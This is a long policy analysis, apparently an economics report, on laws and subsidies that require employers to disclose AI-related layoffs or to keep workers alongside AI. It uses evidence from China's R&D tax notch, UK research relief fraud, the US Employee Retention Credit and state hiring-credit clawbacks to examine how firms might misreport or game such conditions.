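Suppose the insurer lays off 60 claims handlers in one month. In its planning documents, it attributes 20 of the layoffs to new software and 40 to a fall in claims.

| Required link to AI | What has to be true | Does the insurer have to declare? |
|---|---|---|
| "due to the use of" AI | AI helped cause the layoffs | Probably |
| "in whole or primarily" | AI mattered more than all other causes together | No, because it explains a third of the layoffs |
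| "in whole" | AI was the only cause | No |
| "in whole or in substantial part" | AI was an important cause, even if others mattered more | Probably |

A third of the layoffs looks substantial under the enacted wording, but the law does not define "substantial." If an employer put the share at 10%, both the employer and a court would have to guess whether that qualifies.

The causes of layoffs are seldom this easy to separate. The insurer might have kept everyone despite the fall in claims if the software had not made the remaining work faster. It might also have kept everyone after buying the software if claims had held up, because handlers would have worked through a backlog. If both are true, AI was a substantial cause of all 60 layoffs but not the sole cause of any, so the insurer could honestly report 60 AI layoffs under the enacted wording and zero under the June drafts.

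The employer first decides whether AI was a substantial cause of job losses. A worker or official who disagrees must then prove the employer wrong with far less access to the evidence. A subsidy program could reverse this burden by requiring the firm to prove that AI was not a substantial cause before it could keep the money. That would make evasion harder, but an honest firm with poor records could lose its subsidy because it lacked the proof.

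### Connecticut, Albany and Congress

Giella reports that Connecticut's Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, which took effect in October, also uses WARN notices to find out whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. "Connected" appears to be a looser test than California's "substantial part". Oracle's layoffs would arguably meet Connecticut's test because the company wanted to spend the money it saved on AI, even if no AI system took over the work.

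New York's legislature has approved a broader reporting requirement, under which businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In September, supporters were still pressing Governor Hochul to act on the bill, as *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported. An annual report can cover changes that never cause a mass layoff. One proposal for such reports, which National Law Review described in May, included positions left unfilled. But employers would have to judge AI's effects across the whole business, where there may be no single decision for a manager to explain.

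U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, says the data would also cover hiring and retraining.

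Warner's separate bill for a workforce transition fund would have employers sign compacts with the same department. If Congress passed both bills, a company might have to report its AI layoffs to the department that could ask for its grant back. Its lawyers would review the statistical form as carefully as the compact, which would probably make the statistics less reliable.

### When a truthful answer costs money

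An augmentation condition makes this problem much worse than it is for WARN notices. Suppose the insurer has to return its $400,000 tax credit if it admits that AI replaced workers. If it denies this, it keeps the money unless the state can prove the denial false. Let *p* be the probability of such proof and *F* the fine that comes on top of repayment. A false denial then costs *p* × ($400,000 + *F*) on average, so telling the truth is cheaper only if

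*F* > $400,000 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

| Chance that the state proves the denial false | Fine needed to make lying unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 50% | $400,000 |
| 25% | $1.2 million |
| 10% | $3.6 million |
| 5% | $7.6 million |

Many managers would tell the truth anyway, and falsely denying that AI replaced workers can damage a firm's reputation. But the fine needed to deter false denials rises steeply as they become harder to prove, and it is hard to prove why a firm cut jobs.

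Littler notes that SB 951 keeps California's existing penalties. An employer that fails to give a required WARN notice faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, or $30,000 for 60 days. If an employer caught lying lost a $400,000 credit and paid only that $30,000 fine, the state would need a 93% chance of proving the lie to deter it.

Employers that fail to give proper notice can also owe each worker up to 60 days of back pay. For 60 handlers earning $60,000 a year, that is about $590,000. It is unclear whether a court would order back pay if an employer gave the full 60 days' notice and left out only the part about AI, because the workers would have had the time that back pay is meant to replace. An employer can also avoid the civil penalty by paying workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff.

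A bill introduced in New York this year, the automation displacement protection act, ties disclosure to subsidies. Employers that break its rules could lose access to state grants, loans and tax incentives for five years. Because the penalty is for noncompliance rather than replacement, a firm could in principle admit that AI had displaced workers and keep its subsidies, which is better than a rule that punishes only firms that admit it. But admission would still be expensive, because affected workers would get a 90-day transition with continued work, equivalent wages or retraining. Keeping the 60 handlers on full pay for 90 days would cost the insurer about $890,000.

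Firms may also exaggerate AI's role to get money. To qualify for a grant from Warner's transition fund, an employer has to expect AI to materially affect its workers' jobs. It therefore has an incentive to predict large effects when it applies, and to blame the economy if it later misses its retention targets. The Labor Department could compare the two statements, but the employer may have made an honest forecast that turned out wrong.

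Better forms would make lies easier to prove. A state could require a yes-or-no answer signed by a senior manager, so that a firm could not deny AI's role by leaving the question blank. It could also ask for the business case that the firm prepared before buying the software, which often estimates how much labor the purchase will save. If the firm had told its board that the software would let it employ 60 fewer handlers, it would struggle to defend a declaration that AI had nothing to do with 60 layoffs. Once firms expected officials to read these documents, some would write them more carefully, so the requirement would work best for purchases made before it existed.

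### Checking declarations against investor statements

An official could also compare a declaration with what the firm told its shareholders. For example, Dorsey said publicly that Block's business was strong and its gross profit growing, which would make it awkward for the company to blame the same cuts on poor trading.

Statements to investors do seem to contain some information. Goldman Sachs examined what managers at nearly all S&P 500 companies said about AI in the third quarter of 2025. Companies that discussed AI in relation to their workforce had sharply reduced their job openings, Fortune (2025) reported. These companies may have cut openings because of AI, or they may have cut them for other reasons and then talked about AI. The bank still found AI's role in layoffs across the economy to be modest and unproven.

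Comparing a company's subsidy forms with its statements to investors puts some pressure on it to be truthful, because companies that seriously mislead investors can be sued under securities law. A listed company that credited AI for its layoffs in an earnings call but denied it on a subsidy form would have to explain the discrepancy, though it could often do so easily. The earnings call might concern 10,000 jobs worldwide and the form 60 jobs in one office, or the executive might have said only that AI would bring "efficiencies". If subsidy offices routinely made these comparisons, companies would probably choose vaguer words for investors too.

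The method would leave out most firms because they have no public shareholders. For listed companies, it is a cheap way to decide whom to audit, but it is too weak a basis for taking money back.

### Paying insiders to report false declarations

A firm's own employees are the people most likely to know why it cut jobs, and false-claims laws pay them to come forward. The federal False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf against anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for public money. The defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The whistleblower usually receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

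An ordinary WARN notice would seldom give rise to such a case, because the employer isn't asking for money, but a false statement made to keep a subsidy could. If the insurer had received its $400,000 as a federal grant and lied about replacement to keep it, tripled damages could reach $1.2 million, assuming a court treated the whole grant as the loss. A manager who reported the lie could receive between $180,000 and $360,000. In terms of the table above, repayment and fine together would be three times the subsidy, so lying would stop being profitable once the chance of proof passed one in three. The reward would also raise that chance by giving someone with access to the planning documents a reason to hand them over.

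The federal False Claims Act excludes claims made under the tax code, so it would not cover a false declaration for a federal income tax credit. The Internal Revenue Service has its own whistleblower program, but its guaranteed awards generally require more than $2 million in dispute, five times the insurer's credit. New York's false-claims law covers state taxes if the taxpayer has at least $1 million in income or sales and the alleged damages exceed $350,000. A $400,000 New York credit would just qualify, while a small firm's $50,000 credit would not. A legislature that wanted insiders to report false declarations for a new tax credit would have to write a reward into the law creating the credit.

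A vague condition also weakens a whistleblower's case. If nobody can say when AI is a "substantial" cause, a firm can argue that its denial was an honest opinion. This defense has limits, because the Supreme Court held in 2023 that liability under the federal act depends on what the defendant actually believed, even where a rule is ambiguous. An email in which a manager wrote "the software did this, but put down the mild winter" would be powerful evidence. But if the managers had never tried to separate the software's effect from the winter's, there might be no such email to report.

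## How firms meet a subsidy's terms without doing what it pays for

A firm can defeat a subsidy's purpose without lying, which leaves a whistleblower no lie to report. It can shift its effort from what the government wants to what the government measures, or describe its existing work in the subsidy's terms. No augmentation condition has been in force long enough to show how firms would get around it. But governments have long paid firms to do research and hire people, and those programs show how firms met the terms and what made gaming harder.

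### Why paying for one result can reduce another

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard explanation. In its model, a principal pays an agent to do several kinds of work that the principal can't measure equally well. Teachers are the usual example. If a school pays them for test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't measure. Without cheating, the teachers have put more of their limited time into the work that the school made more profitable.

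The payment should therefore allow for what it displaces. In the simplest version, with one measured and one unmeasured task and an agent who doesn't mind risk, the best payment for each unit of the measured result is

*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of the measured result, *B*₂ is the value of a unit of the unmeasured result, and *d* is the number of unmeasured units the agent gives up for each extra measured one. Suppose the state values each claims handler the insurer keeps for another year at $10,000, and each hour of useful training at $50. If the insurer cuts 120 hours of training for each extra handler it keeps, the state loses $6,000 of training and should pay only $4,000 per handler, and if the insurer cuts 200 hours, the state should pay nothing.

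This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom can explain why some employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their staff respond strongly to incentives. The more strongly staff respond, the more harm an incentive does if it draws effort away from something valuable. But *d* can also be negative. For example, an insurer that has promised to keep its handlers has more reason to train them, so paying for retention might also lead to some augmentation.

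In the model, effort shifts between real tasks. Gaming adds activities that only raise the measured result, such as rewriting job titles. The table pairs four forms of gaming with the moves firms would probably make if a subsidy required them to use AI to augment workers, and its last column is inference.

| Form of gaming | Documented case | Likely counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Chinese firms that booked office costs as research | New job titles, or ordinary training booked as AI training |
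| False or careless claims | UK research relief and the US Employee Retention Credit | Replacement booked as restructuring |
| Turnover and timing | State credits that raised hiring more than employment | Staff cut before the baseline date |
| Work moved out of view | US claims filed through third-party employers | Work sent to contractors or sister companies |

### Relabelling research in China

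China's InnoCom program taxed the profits of approved high-technology firms at 15%. After a reform in 2008, the normal rate was 25%, and to qualify for the lower one a firm had to spend at least 6% of its sales on research if it was small, 4% if it was medium-sized and 3% if it was large. Economists call such a threshold a notch because crossing it changes the tax on all of a firm's profits. For example, a large firm with sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million would see its tax fall from 7.5 million to 4.5 million once it reported 9 million yuan of research. If it had spent only 8.9 million, reporting another 100,000 would save it 3 million in tax.

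In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Chen, Liu and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year to study how firms responded. They counted the firms at each level of research spending and found that many reported just enough to qualify. Small firms clustered only at 6%, medium firms only at 4% and large firms only at 3%. To estimate what firms would have reported without the tax cut, they fitted a smooth curve to firms too far from the threshold to be affected by it, then extended the curve across the gap. In 2011, large firms near the threshold reported on average 25% more research than the curve implied, medium firms 17% more and small firms 10% more.

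The clusters show that firms reported more research, but not that they did more. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues looked at administrative expenses, which in Chinese accounts include research alongside office equipment, business travel and the like. Firms' other administrative expenses dropped exactly where they qualified for the tax cut. At large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report. The economists found no such drop when they tested a group of firms at another group's threshold. Firms were "gaming the system a little bit", one of the economists, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, said in Duke Chronicle's *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for tax cuts, study finds* (2018).

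To estimate how much of the reported research was relabelled spending, Chen and colleagues built a model in which each firm can do real research, relabel other costs or ignore the program, and fitted it to these patterns. They estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. The relabelled share of the increase would be larger, since firms would have done some of the research without the tax cut. The estimate assumes that the drop in other expenses reflects relabelling. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may instead have moved money from administration into real research, or started to count research they had previously overlooked.

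Firms did not appear to manipulate their sales figures, although reporting lower sales would also have raised their research ratio. China's value-added tax gives the authorities invoices from a firm's business partners, so a false sales figure could conflict with their records. Invoices also made it hard to invent research costs. They did little to prevent relabelling, because the firm really had bought the office equipment and only its purpose was in doubt.

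An augmentation condition would probably lead to the same kind of relabelling. The insurer could rename its claims handlers "AI claims specialists" without changing their work. Under the training credit that Gottheimer and Lawler propose, it could book $300,000 of its existing staff courses as AI training and collect 30%, or $90,000, without adding any training. The handler who only clicks "approve" is a similar case, except that the insurer relabels a decision instead of a job.

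A tax office could partly reuse the test that exposed the Chinese firms. It could make firms report all their training costs, not only those for AI, and look for a fall in other training costs that matches the rise in AI training costs. Data from thousands of firms would show roughly how common relabelling was, but the pattern wouldn't prove that a particular firm had relabelled anything, because its managers might really have replaced an old course with a better one. Invoices would help to check courses bought from outside, but not sessions run by the firm's own staff.

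Job titles would be even harder to police. InnoCom also required that 10% of a firm's workers be research staff, and Chen and colleagues note that tax authorities struggle to verify who a firm employs. A rule requiring a certain share of staff to hold "augmented" jobs would have the same weakness, and officials would find such a job harder to recognize than a laboratory.

### Careless claims for research relief in the UK

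Many UK firms claimed money for research when they had done none. Companies can reduce their tax, or in some cases receive a payment, if they carry out research and development. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, first estimated that error and fraud took 5.5% of the relief in the scheme for small and medium-sized firms in 2020–21. TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) reported that HMRC raised the estimate to 24.4% after examining a random sample of claims in detail.

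In a second sample, for 2021–22, about half of the claims had something wrong with them. In 30% of them the firm had done no qualifying research at all, according to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). Inspectors saw signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of cases. Some of the other firms may also have known their claims were weak, since they could send in the same paperwork as a firm that trusted a bad adviser. But ignorance and carelessness probably explain much of the loss. Among hotels, restaurants and caterers, 91% of the money claimed was invalid, and the figure for first-time claimants was 64%. HMRC illustrates the problem with a restaurant whose agent persuades it to claim £4,000 for developing recipes and keeps £1,600 as a fee.

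From August 2023, the UK required firms to send details of the research with every claim and name a responsible company officer and any advisers. Previously, about half had sent no supporting information. Around the same time, new rules stopped most agents from receiving their clients' payments, because in over 90% of the claims that looked fraudulent, the money had gone to a bank account other than the claimant's. HMRC also increased its staff for this work from around 100 to more than 500 over three years, and the share of claims it checked rose from 10% to 17% in one year.

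| Tax year | Error and fraud as a share of all research relief | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |

Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) gives the figure for 2022–23, and HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the latest one. The latest rate could plausibly be from 3.8% to 11.1%, but even the top of that range is well below the rate two years earlier. The measures overlapped, and the UK was also changing the generosity of the relief, so the figures can't show how much each change contributed. Part of the improvement came from firms that stopped applying. The number of claims fell by 21% between 2021–22 and 2022–23, with some of the largest reductions in sectors such as hospitality,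 where HMRC expects little research.

In *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*, the UK's public auditor, the NAO, qualified its opinion on HMRC's spending, partly because of remaining error and fraud in research relief. The stricter checks burdened honest firms. The average check took 246 days in 2023–24. TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* mentions tribunal cases in which HMRC had refused legitimate claims, and a parliamentary committee's criticism that HMRC's program did not focus enough on serious fraud.

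A tax credit for augmentation would probably attract similar agents. An agent could tell a restaurant that its new booking software augments the waiters and ask for 40% of the credit. The rules on naming advisers and paying firms directly would be easy to reuse because they don't depend on what the subsidy is for.

Random inspection would work less well for augmentation claims than for research claims. HMRC's inspectors could usually decide whether a firm had done research, but an inspector might study the insurer for months and still not know whether it cut the twelve jobs because of software or a mild winter. Suppose inspectors examine 500 randomly chosen augmentation claims, find 50 invalid and cannot decide 150. The true error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, even before allowing for sampling error.

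### The Employee Retention Credit

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the U.S. Employee Retention Credit subsidized employers that kept staff on the payroll. GAO, Congress's audit office, put the credit's cost at about $283 billion by June 2025 in *COVID-19 Relief* (2026). That was more than triple the estimate made when Congress extended the credit in 2021, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Closes Out $283 Billion in Employee Retention Credit Claims* (2026).

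Besides keeping staff, most employers could qualify only if their revenue had fallen sharply or a government order had fully or partly suspended their business. The law did not define "suspended" or "order", and no central list of state and local orders existed. Employers did not have to state on the tax return which of the two grounds applied. Promoters took advantage of the confusion and urged employers to apply. IRS officials told GAO that promoters may have said employers had nothing to lose, because until July 2025 the standard penalty for erroneous refund claims did not cover employment taxes. If the IRS spotted a bad claim before paying it, the employer usually just didn't get the money.

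In September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new claims and began building a model to score their risk. It reviewed more than 1 million claims worth over $86 billion. In June 2024 it announced that between 10% and 20% showed clear signs of error and another 60% to 70% carried an unacceptable level of risk. By August it had sent 28,000 refusals (IRS, 2024). These percentages can't be applied to the whole $283 billion, because they reflect risk scores rather than findings of error and describe claims that arrived during a marketing boom. Unlike HMRC, the IRS never estimated an error rate for the whole program, which GAO has criticized.

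The IRS had earlier relaxed its pre-payment checks to get through the backlog. Treasury's tax inspectorate, TIGTA, estimated that this let through $2 billion in erroneous claims and urged the IRS to consider reviewing nearly 185,000 claims worth almost $42 billion, according to Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA says IRS should review $42 billion in ERC claims*. TIGTA's *Management Took Actions to Address Erroneous Employee Retention Credit Claims* (2024) records that the IRS agreed only in part, citing limited resources and the time left to act.

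GAO believes that asking employers on the form why they were eligible would probably have cost less than halting the program and building a model afterwards. IRS officials were not sure that more questions would have helped, and doubted that they could process the answers quickly. They had some reason for doubt. When the IRS compared retention claims with data on a separate pandemic loan program, to find employers that might have used the same wages for both, it flagged 96,653 employers and selected 652 for examination. Examining an employer takes more staff time than flagging one.

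The credit also paid out very late. Employers received about 83% of the refunds, or $235 billion, from 2022 onward, when unemployment had returned to its pre-pandemic level. Some may have kept staff in 2020 because they expected the money. But Congress widened eligibility after the fact, so many employers could claim a windfall for wages they had paid when they had no prospect of a credit.

Under an augmentation condition, firms would probably use vague grounds in a similar way, by recording the replacement of workers as restructuring. The insurer could merge two offices in the month its software goes live and attribute the loss of 30 jobs to the merger. Its managers might believe this, unlike in the deliberate false declaration discussed earlier. An adviser could convince them that the merger was the real cause, just as promoters convinced employers that some local order had suspended their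 business.

Three lessons from the credit would carry over. The government could require firms to state their grounds when they claim, with dates and the jobs concerned. It could penalize careless claims as well as lies. And it could refuse claims for periods that ended before the firm applied, since no payment can change a decision already made. Checking the stated grounds would be harder than it was for the IRS, which could compare a claimed fall in revenue with income tax returns and knew that most shutdown orders had ended by the third quarter of 2021. If a firm attributed job losses to a merger, the government could check the merger's date, but that wouldn't show what caused the losses.

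### Turnover and the baseline date

A firm can collect a hiring credit without creating any jobs or claiming anything false. Suppose a state pays $3,000 for every new hire. A firm of 200 people that loses 40 during the year and replaces them collects $120,000 and still employs 200. If it could find equally good recruits at no cost, it would profit from pushing people out.

Some US firms may have claimed state hiring credits around the Great Recession without adding jobs. The San Francisco Fed's *State Hiring Credits and Recent Job Growth*, which draws on work by Neumark and Grijalva, reports that some state credits seemed to produce more hiring than net job growth. Firms may have dismissed workers to replace them, or they may have claimed credits for vacancies they would have filled anyway.

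The obvious remedy is to pay for net growth. PPIC's *A Hiring Incentive That Works* explains that firms applying for the California Competes Tax Credit commit to a number of net new jobs and name the credit they need in return, and that those asking for less relative to what they offer are more likely to win. Under this rule, a firm earns nothing by replacing one worker with another. The competition might also discourage firms from asking for more than they need, but a firm that planned to hire anyway can afford to ask for the least.

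Once a subsidy depends on net change, however, a firm gains from a low starting figure. An augmentation condition would have the same problem, and firms would probably cut staff before the baseline date. If the insurer's target is its headcount on the day it buys the software, it could let 20 handlers go in September, buy in October and promise to keep the remaining 180. It would have to manage without the 20 for a few weeks, perhaps with overtime, but the $400,000 credit would outweigh that.

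An average over a longer period would remove most of the gain. If the insurer had 200 handlers in seven of the previous eight quarters and 180 in the last, its baseline would be 197.5, and 17.5 of the 20 cuts would still count against it. The government could do better by using quarters that ended before anyone proposed the subsidy, because firms could not have timed their layoffs around it. However, an older baseline fits a growing or shrinking firm less well.

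Turnover could also hide a change in the quality of jobs. The insurer could keep its headcount at 200 while replacing experienced handlers with part-time trainees who only confirm the software's decisions. In states that collect data on hours, officials could detect the shift to part-time work. The promise suggested earlier, which protects everyone employed on the day of purchase, would go further, since a new recruit could not take a protected worker's place. The firm could still make protected workers want to leave, and officials would see only that they had resigned.

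### Work that leaves the record

A firm can also meet a condition by moving work to where the condition doesn't apply. The evidence that firms do this is weaker than for the other forms of gaming, and the closest case in the Employee Retention Credit involves unclear records, not proven evasion.

Many small US employers use a professional employer organization, a company that handles payroll and files employment taxes for its clients. Most of these organizations file a single return under their own tax number, and that return can cover thousands of clients. To claim the retention credit for clients, the organizations had to attach a schedule listing each one, but IRS officials told GAO that the organizations did not do so consistently. The IRS therefore couldn't always tell whether a $100 million claim came from one large employer or many small ones. It considered $10 billion of these organizations'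 claims at very high risk of being improper. It proposed electronic filing and a penalty for omitting the schedule, but the Treasury did not publish its usual collection of tax proposals that year.

An augmentation condition would leave more room for this because the firm could move the work as well as the paperwork. Three versions seem likely, though all are inferences:

- **Contractors.** The insurer hands its water damage claims to an outside company, whose software decides them. The insurer can truthfully report that it has not used AI to replace anyone.
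- **Sister companies.** The insurer's parent group owns a second insurer with 150 handlers, which has not applied for the credit. The group automates the second company's work, lets 100 people go and sends the claims that still need a person to the subsidized company. That company keeps all 200 of its handlers busy and passes every test.
- **Relocation.** The group closes an office in another state and moves some of its staff to the subsidized one. The state that pays sees new jobs, although the group employs fewer people than before.

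Counting the whole group as one employer would address the use of a sister company, and would also address relocation if the count covered every state. US tax law already treats companies under common control as a single employer for some credits. A group-wide count would still require payroll records from several states and possibly from abroad. Experience with the client schedule suggests that firms will leave such records incomplete unless they are penalized for omissions.

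Contractors are the hardest of the three to audit. The insurer's accounts would show what it paid the outside company, and an auditor could ask for a list of payments for work that employees used to do. But the United States has no value-added tax, so its tax authorities lack the central record of invoices that China's have. An invoice for 5,000 decided claims also would not show whether people or software had decided them. The subsidy agreement could require the insurer to get that information from its suppliers, but this would extend the audit to companies that never asked for a subsidy.

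### The size of the reward

Each rule that blocks one way of gaming the subsidy makes the others more attractive. If the government adds an hours test to a headcount test, the insurer can no longer use part-timers, but it gains more from sending work to a contractor. The multitask model suggests also paying less for the measured result. Gaming has its own costs, such as advisers' fees and awkward reorganizations. If these total $50,000, gaming is profitable for a $400,000 credit but not for a $40,000 one.

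In simulations by Chen and colleagues, larger tax cuts and lower thresholds drew in less productive firms with stronger motives to relabel other spending as research. The simulations also suggest that where relabelling is common, a tax cut with a threshold few firms reach can produce real research at lower cost than a credit open to every firm, because officials can concentrate their checks on fewer applicants. By the same logic, an augmentation subsidy would be less prone to relabelling with 100 closely watched recipients than with 10,000.

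Shrinking the credit gives the insurer less reason to game the condition, but also less reason to keep workers. A credit of $40,000 would give it little reason to do either, because that would not cover one claims handler's salary for a year.

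## How clawbacks are meant to work and whether they change hiring

A clawback is meant to let a state offer a credit large enough to matter and take it back from firms that break their promises. Ledebur and Woodward (1990), in *Adding a Stick to the Carrot*, argued that American states and cities could avoid expensive mistakes by tying incentives to written job guarantees, as European regional policymakers had done. Besides clawbacks, they discussed penalties, rescissions (canceling the deal) and recalibrations (adjusting its terms). These tools change a firm's behavior only if the firm loses more than it gains by breaking its promise.

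### What a firm stands to lose

Let *g* be what a firm gains each year by replacing one worker with AI, after paying for the software, and *S* the yearly subsidy for that worker's job. If the firm replaces the worker, the state detects it with probability *p* and then gets its money back with probability *q*. It may also add a fine of *f* times the subsidy. A firm that cares only about money keeps the job only if

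*g* ≤ *p* × *q* × (1 + *f*) × *S*.

Suppose the state pays the insurer $8,000 a year for each claims handler and charges no fine. If *p* and *q* are both 50%, as in the opening example, replacing a handler costs the insurer $2,000 on average. If the software saves $60,000 a year per handler, the insurer will replace the handler. It would do so even if the state caught every replacement and always got its money back, because it would lose only $8,000.

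The insurer's actual credit is much smaller than this. Spread over 200 handlers and three years, $400,000 comes to $667 per handler per year.

A fine could make up the difference, but it would have to be very large:

| Chance that the state detects a replacement and recovers the money | Expected loss per job with no fine | Fine per job needed to stop the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,000 | $232,000 |
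| 50% | $4,000 | $112,000 |
| 100% | $8,000 | $52,000 |

Triple repayment, as under the False Claims Act, would raise the loss to at most $24,000. The deterrent is also weaker than the formula implies if the state sometimes penalizes honest firms. Under the 5% headcount rule described earlier, a firm that replaces workers has a 50% chance of being penalized and an honest firm has a 31% chance, so replacing workers adds only 19 percentage points to the risk. With the same 50% chance of recovery, the expected loss from replacing workers falls from $2,000 to about $760.

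A firm's worries about its reputation, its remaining staff or its chances of winning the next grant may work in the opposite direction. But *g* will tend to rise as software improves, while a contract usually fixes *S* for years.

A firm weighs a breach differently if it could lose its whole subsidy. *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*, by Neumark and Grijalva, gives examples of partial and full repayment. Under an Iowa program, a business that falls short must repay all or part of its incentives. Under an Arkansas program, a business that does not create 100 jobs within 24 months must repay everything it received, plus a penalty and interest. Both states can grant extensions.

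At $8,000 per handler, the insurer's subsidy would be $1.6 million a year. With a one-in-four chance of losing it all, the expected loss from a breach is $400,000. Replacing six handlers would save only $360,000, so the insurer would leave them in place. Replacing seven would save $420,000, and each further replacement would add to the savings without increasing the expected loss. The all-or-nothing rule therefore deters small cuts but doesn't deter further cuts once a firm has breached it. An insurer that went from 200 handlers to ten would save $11.4 million a year and lose at most $1.6 million.

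### Which jobs a subsidy can save

A subsidy with job-by-job clawback changes the outcome only for jobs where the firm would gain from replacing the worker, but by less than the expected loss from clawback. If the firm would gain nothing, it keeps the job anyway and the payment is a windfall. If it would gain more than the expected loss, it replaces the worker and risks having to repay the subsidy.

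An invented breakdown of the insurer's 200 handlers shows what this can cost:

| Handlers | Yearly gain from replacing each one | With a 25% chance of repayment | With certain repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | None | Keeps them anyway | Keeps them anyway |
| 10 | Up to $2,000 | Keeps them because of the subsidy | Keeps them because of the subsidy |
| 10 | $2,000 to $8,000 | Replaces them | Keeps them because of the subsidy |
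| 30 | More than $8,000 | Replaces them | Replaces them |

The state pays out $1.6 million. If there is a 25% chance of repayment, it gets back $80,000 on average and saves ten jobs, at a net cost of $152,000 each. If repayment is certain, it gets back $240,000 and saves 20 jobs, at $68,000 each, which is still more than a handler's $60,000 salary. Better enforcement more than halves the cost per job, but in both cases $1.2 million goes to jobs that were never in danger. A clawback can't recover that money because the insurer kept its promise.

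Windfalls on this scale are plausible. In *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, Bartik (2018) concluded that at least 75% of firms that receive incentives would have made a similar decision about locating, expanding or staying without them. He also thinks many studies overestimate how often incentives change a firm's decision. His figure concerns firms choosing where to do business, so the share could differ for firms deciding whether to automate.

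To avoid windfalls, the state would have to pay only for jobs close to the line, so it would need to know *g* for each job. The insurer has a rough idea of *g* from its own business case for the software. But if the state paid only for jobs at risk, the insurer would have a reason to say that all 200 were at risk.

### State hiring credits with and without clawbacks

The most direct evidence on whether clawbacks change hiring comes from US states. Neumark and Grijalva listed 147 state hiring credits that existed at some time between 1969 and 2012. Of these, 54 let the state take back money from firms that missed their targets, which Neumark and Grijalva call recapture. The other 93 had no such provision or didn't mention one.

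They compared monthly employment in the year after a state adopted a credit with employment in other states. Because a state might adopt a credit just as its economy turns, they adjusted for the growth expected from each state's mix of industries. They also adjusted for the minimum wage and the governor's party and, for 2007–2011, for federal stimulus spending and the earlier rise in house prices. The table gives the estimated change in total state employment after a year, with the standard error in brackets.

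| Period | Credits with recapture | Credits without recapture |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2011 | +0.28% (0.21) | +0.13% (0.17) |
| 1995–2011 | +0.42% (0.30) | +0.01% (0.19) |
| 2007–2011 | +0.82% (0.42) | −0.49% (0.34) |

Credits with recapture did better in every period, but the estimates are imprecise. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation, and only the 0.82% estimate comes close. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of credit is even weaker in the longer periods. For 1995–2011, the gap is 0.41 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.36 if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

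The effect for 2007–2011, around the Great Recession, would be large for a tax credit, but it depends on only four changes in which states had recapture credits. Neumark and Grijalva also tested many kinds of credit at once, which makes it more likely that one would look effective by chance. After they corrected for this, the effect at one year was no longer statistically significant, although the effect at four months passed one of their two tests. When they used the 1991–2011 data to estimate a separate effect for recessions and the year after each, credits with recapture had about zero effect after a year. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that clawbacks work especially well in a slump.

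States also didn't add clawbacks at random. A state that writes one into its law may run its programs better in other ways. Neumark and Grijalva also did not estimate the effects of all the credits' features together.

Their hiring data also suggest that clawbacks did not prevent the turnover described earlier. In 2007–2011, credits with recapture raised hiring by about 12% after a year but employment by only 1.2%. The first figure is a percentage of hires and the second is a percentage of all jobs, so the gap in people is smaller than it looks. In a state with 1,000 workers where employers normally hired 150 people a quarter, the estimates would imply about 73 extra hires over five quarters but only 12 extra jobs. Neumark and Grijalva had too few credits to test whether turnover would have been higher without recapture.

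Jensen (2016), in *Job creation and firm-specific location incentives*, studied individual business establishments in Kansas and surveyed firms. He found that incentives had no discernible effect on job creation. The state comparison gives a similar picture of ordinary incentives, since Neumark and Grijalva's estimate for all hiring credits pooled over 1995–2011 was 0.01%, also indistinguishable from zero. The two studies measure different things, however, because total state employment includes jobs at suppliers and other firms that never received a credit, while Jensen looked at establishments. Neither study observes the same program with and without a clawback, which would be the cleanest test.

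### A program with strict terms

The California Competes Tax Credit shows what a program with enforceable terms can achieve. Firms commit to yearly targets for jobs, pay and investment over five years, and can claim the credit for a year only after they meet that year's target. A firm that falls short early has no credit to return, so *q* is effectively 1 for that year. The state can also take back credits if the firm doesn't keep the new jobs for three years after the contract ends.

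*Firm Responses to Hiring and Investment Subsidies* (Hyman, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses an unusually good method to estimate what firms would have done without a credit. California gives each applicant a score, which is the credit it requests divided by the pay and investment it promises. Officials set a cutoff by starting with the lowest score and working upward until the requests total twice the available budget. Firms below the cutoff go on to a second review, in which officials choose the winners. No applicant can aim for the cutoff, because it depends on everyone else's application. Firms just above and just below it should therefore be similar, apart from their chance of a credit.

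The researchers compared 1,600 to 1,800 applicants from 2014 to 2017. Within three years, those that met the cutoff had increased their employment in California by 11% to 32% more than those that missed it, depending on the method. The preferred estimate was 30%. Firms with operations elsewhere did not appear to offset this growth by cutting jobs in other states.

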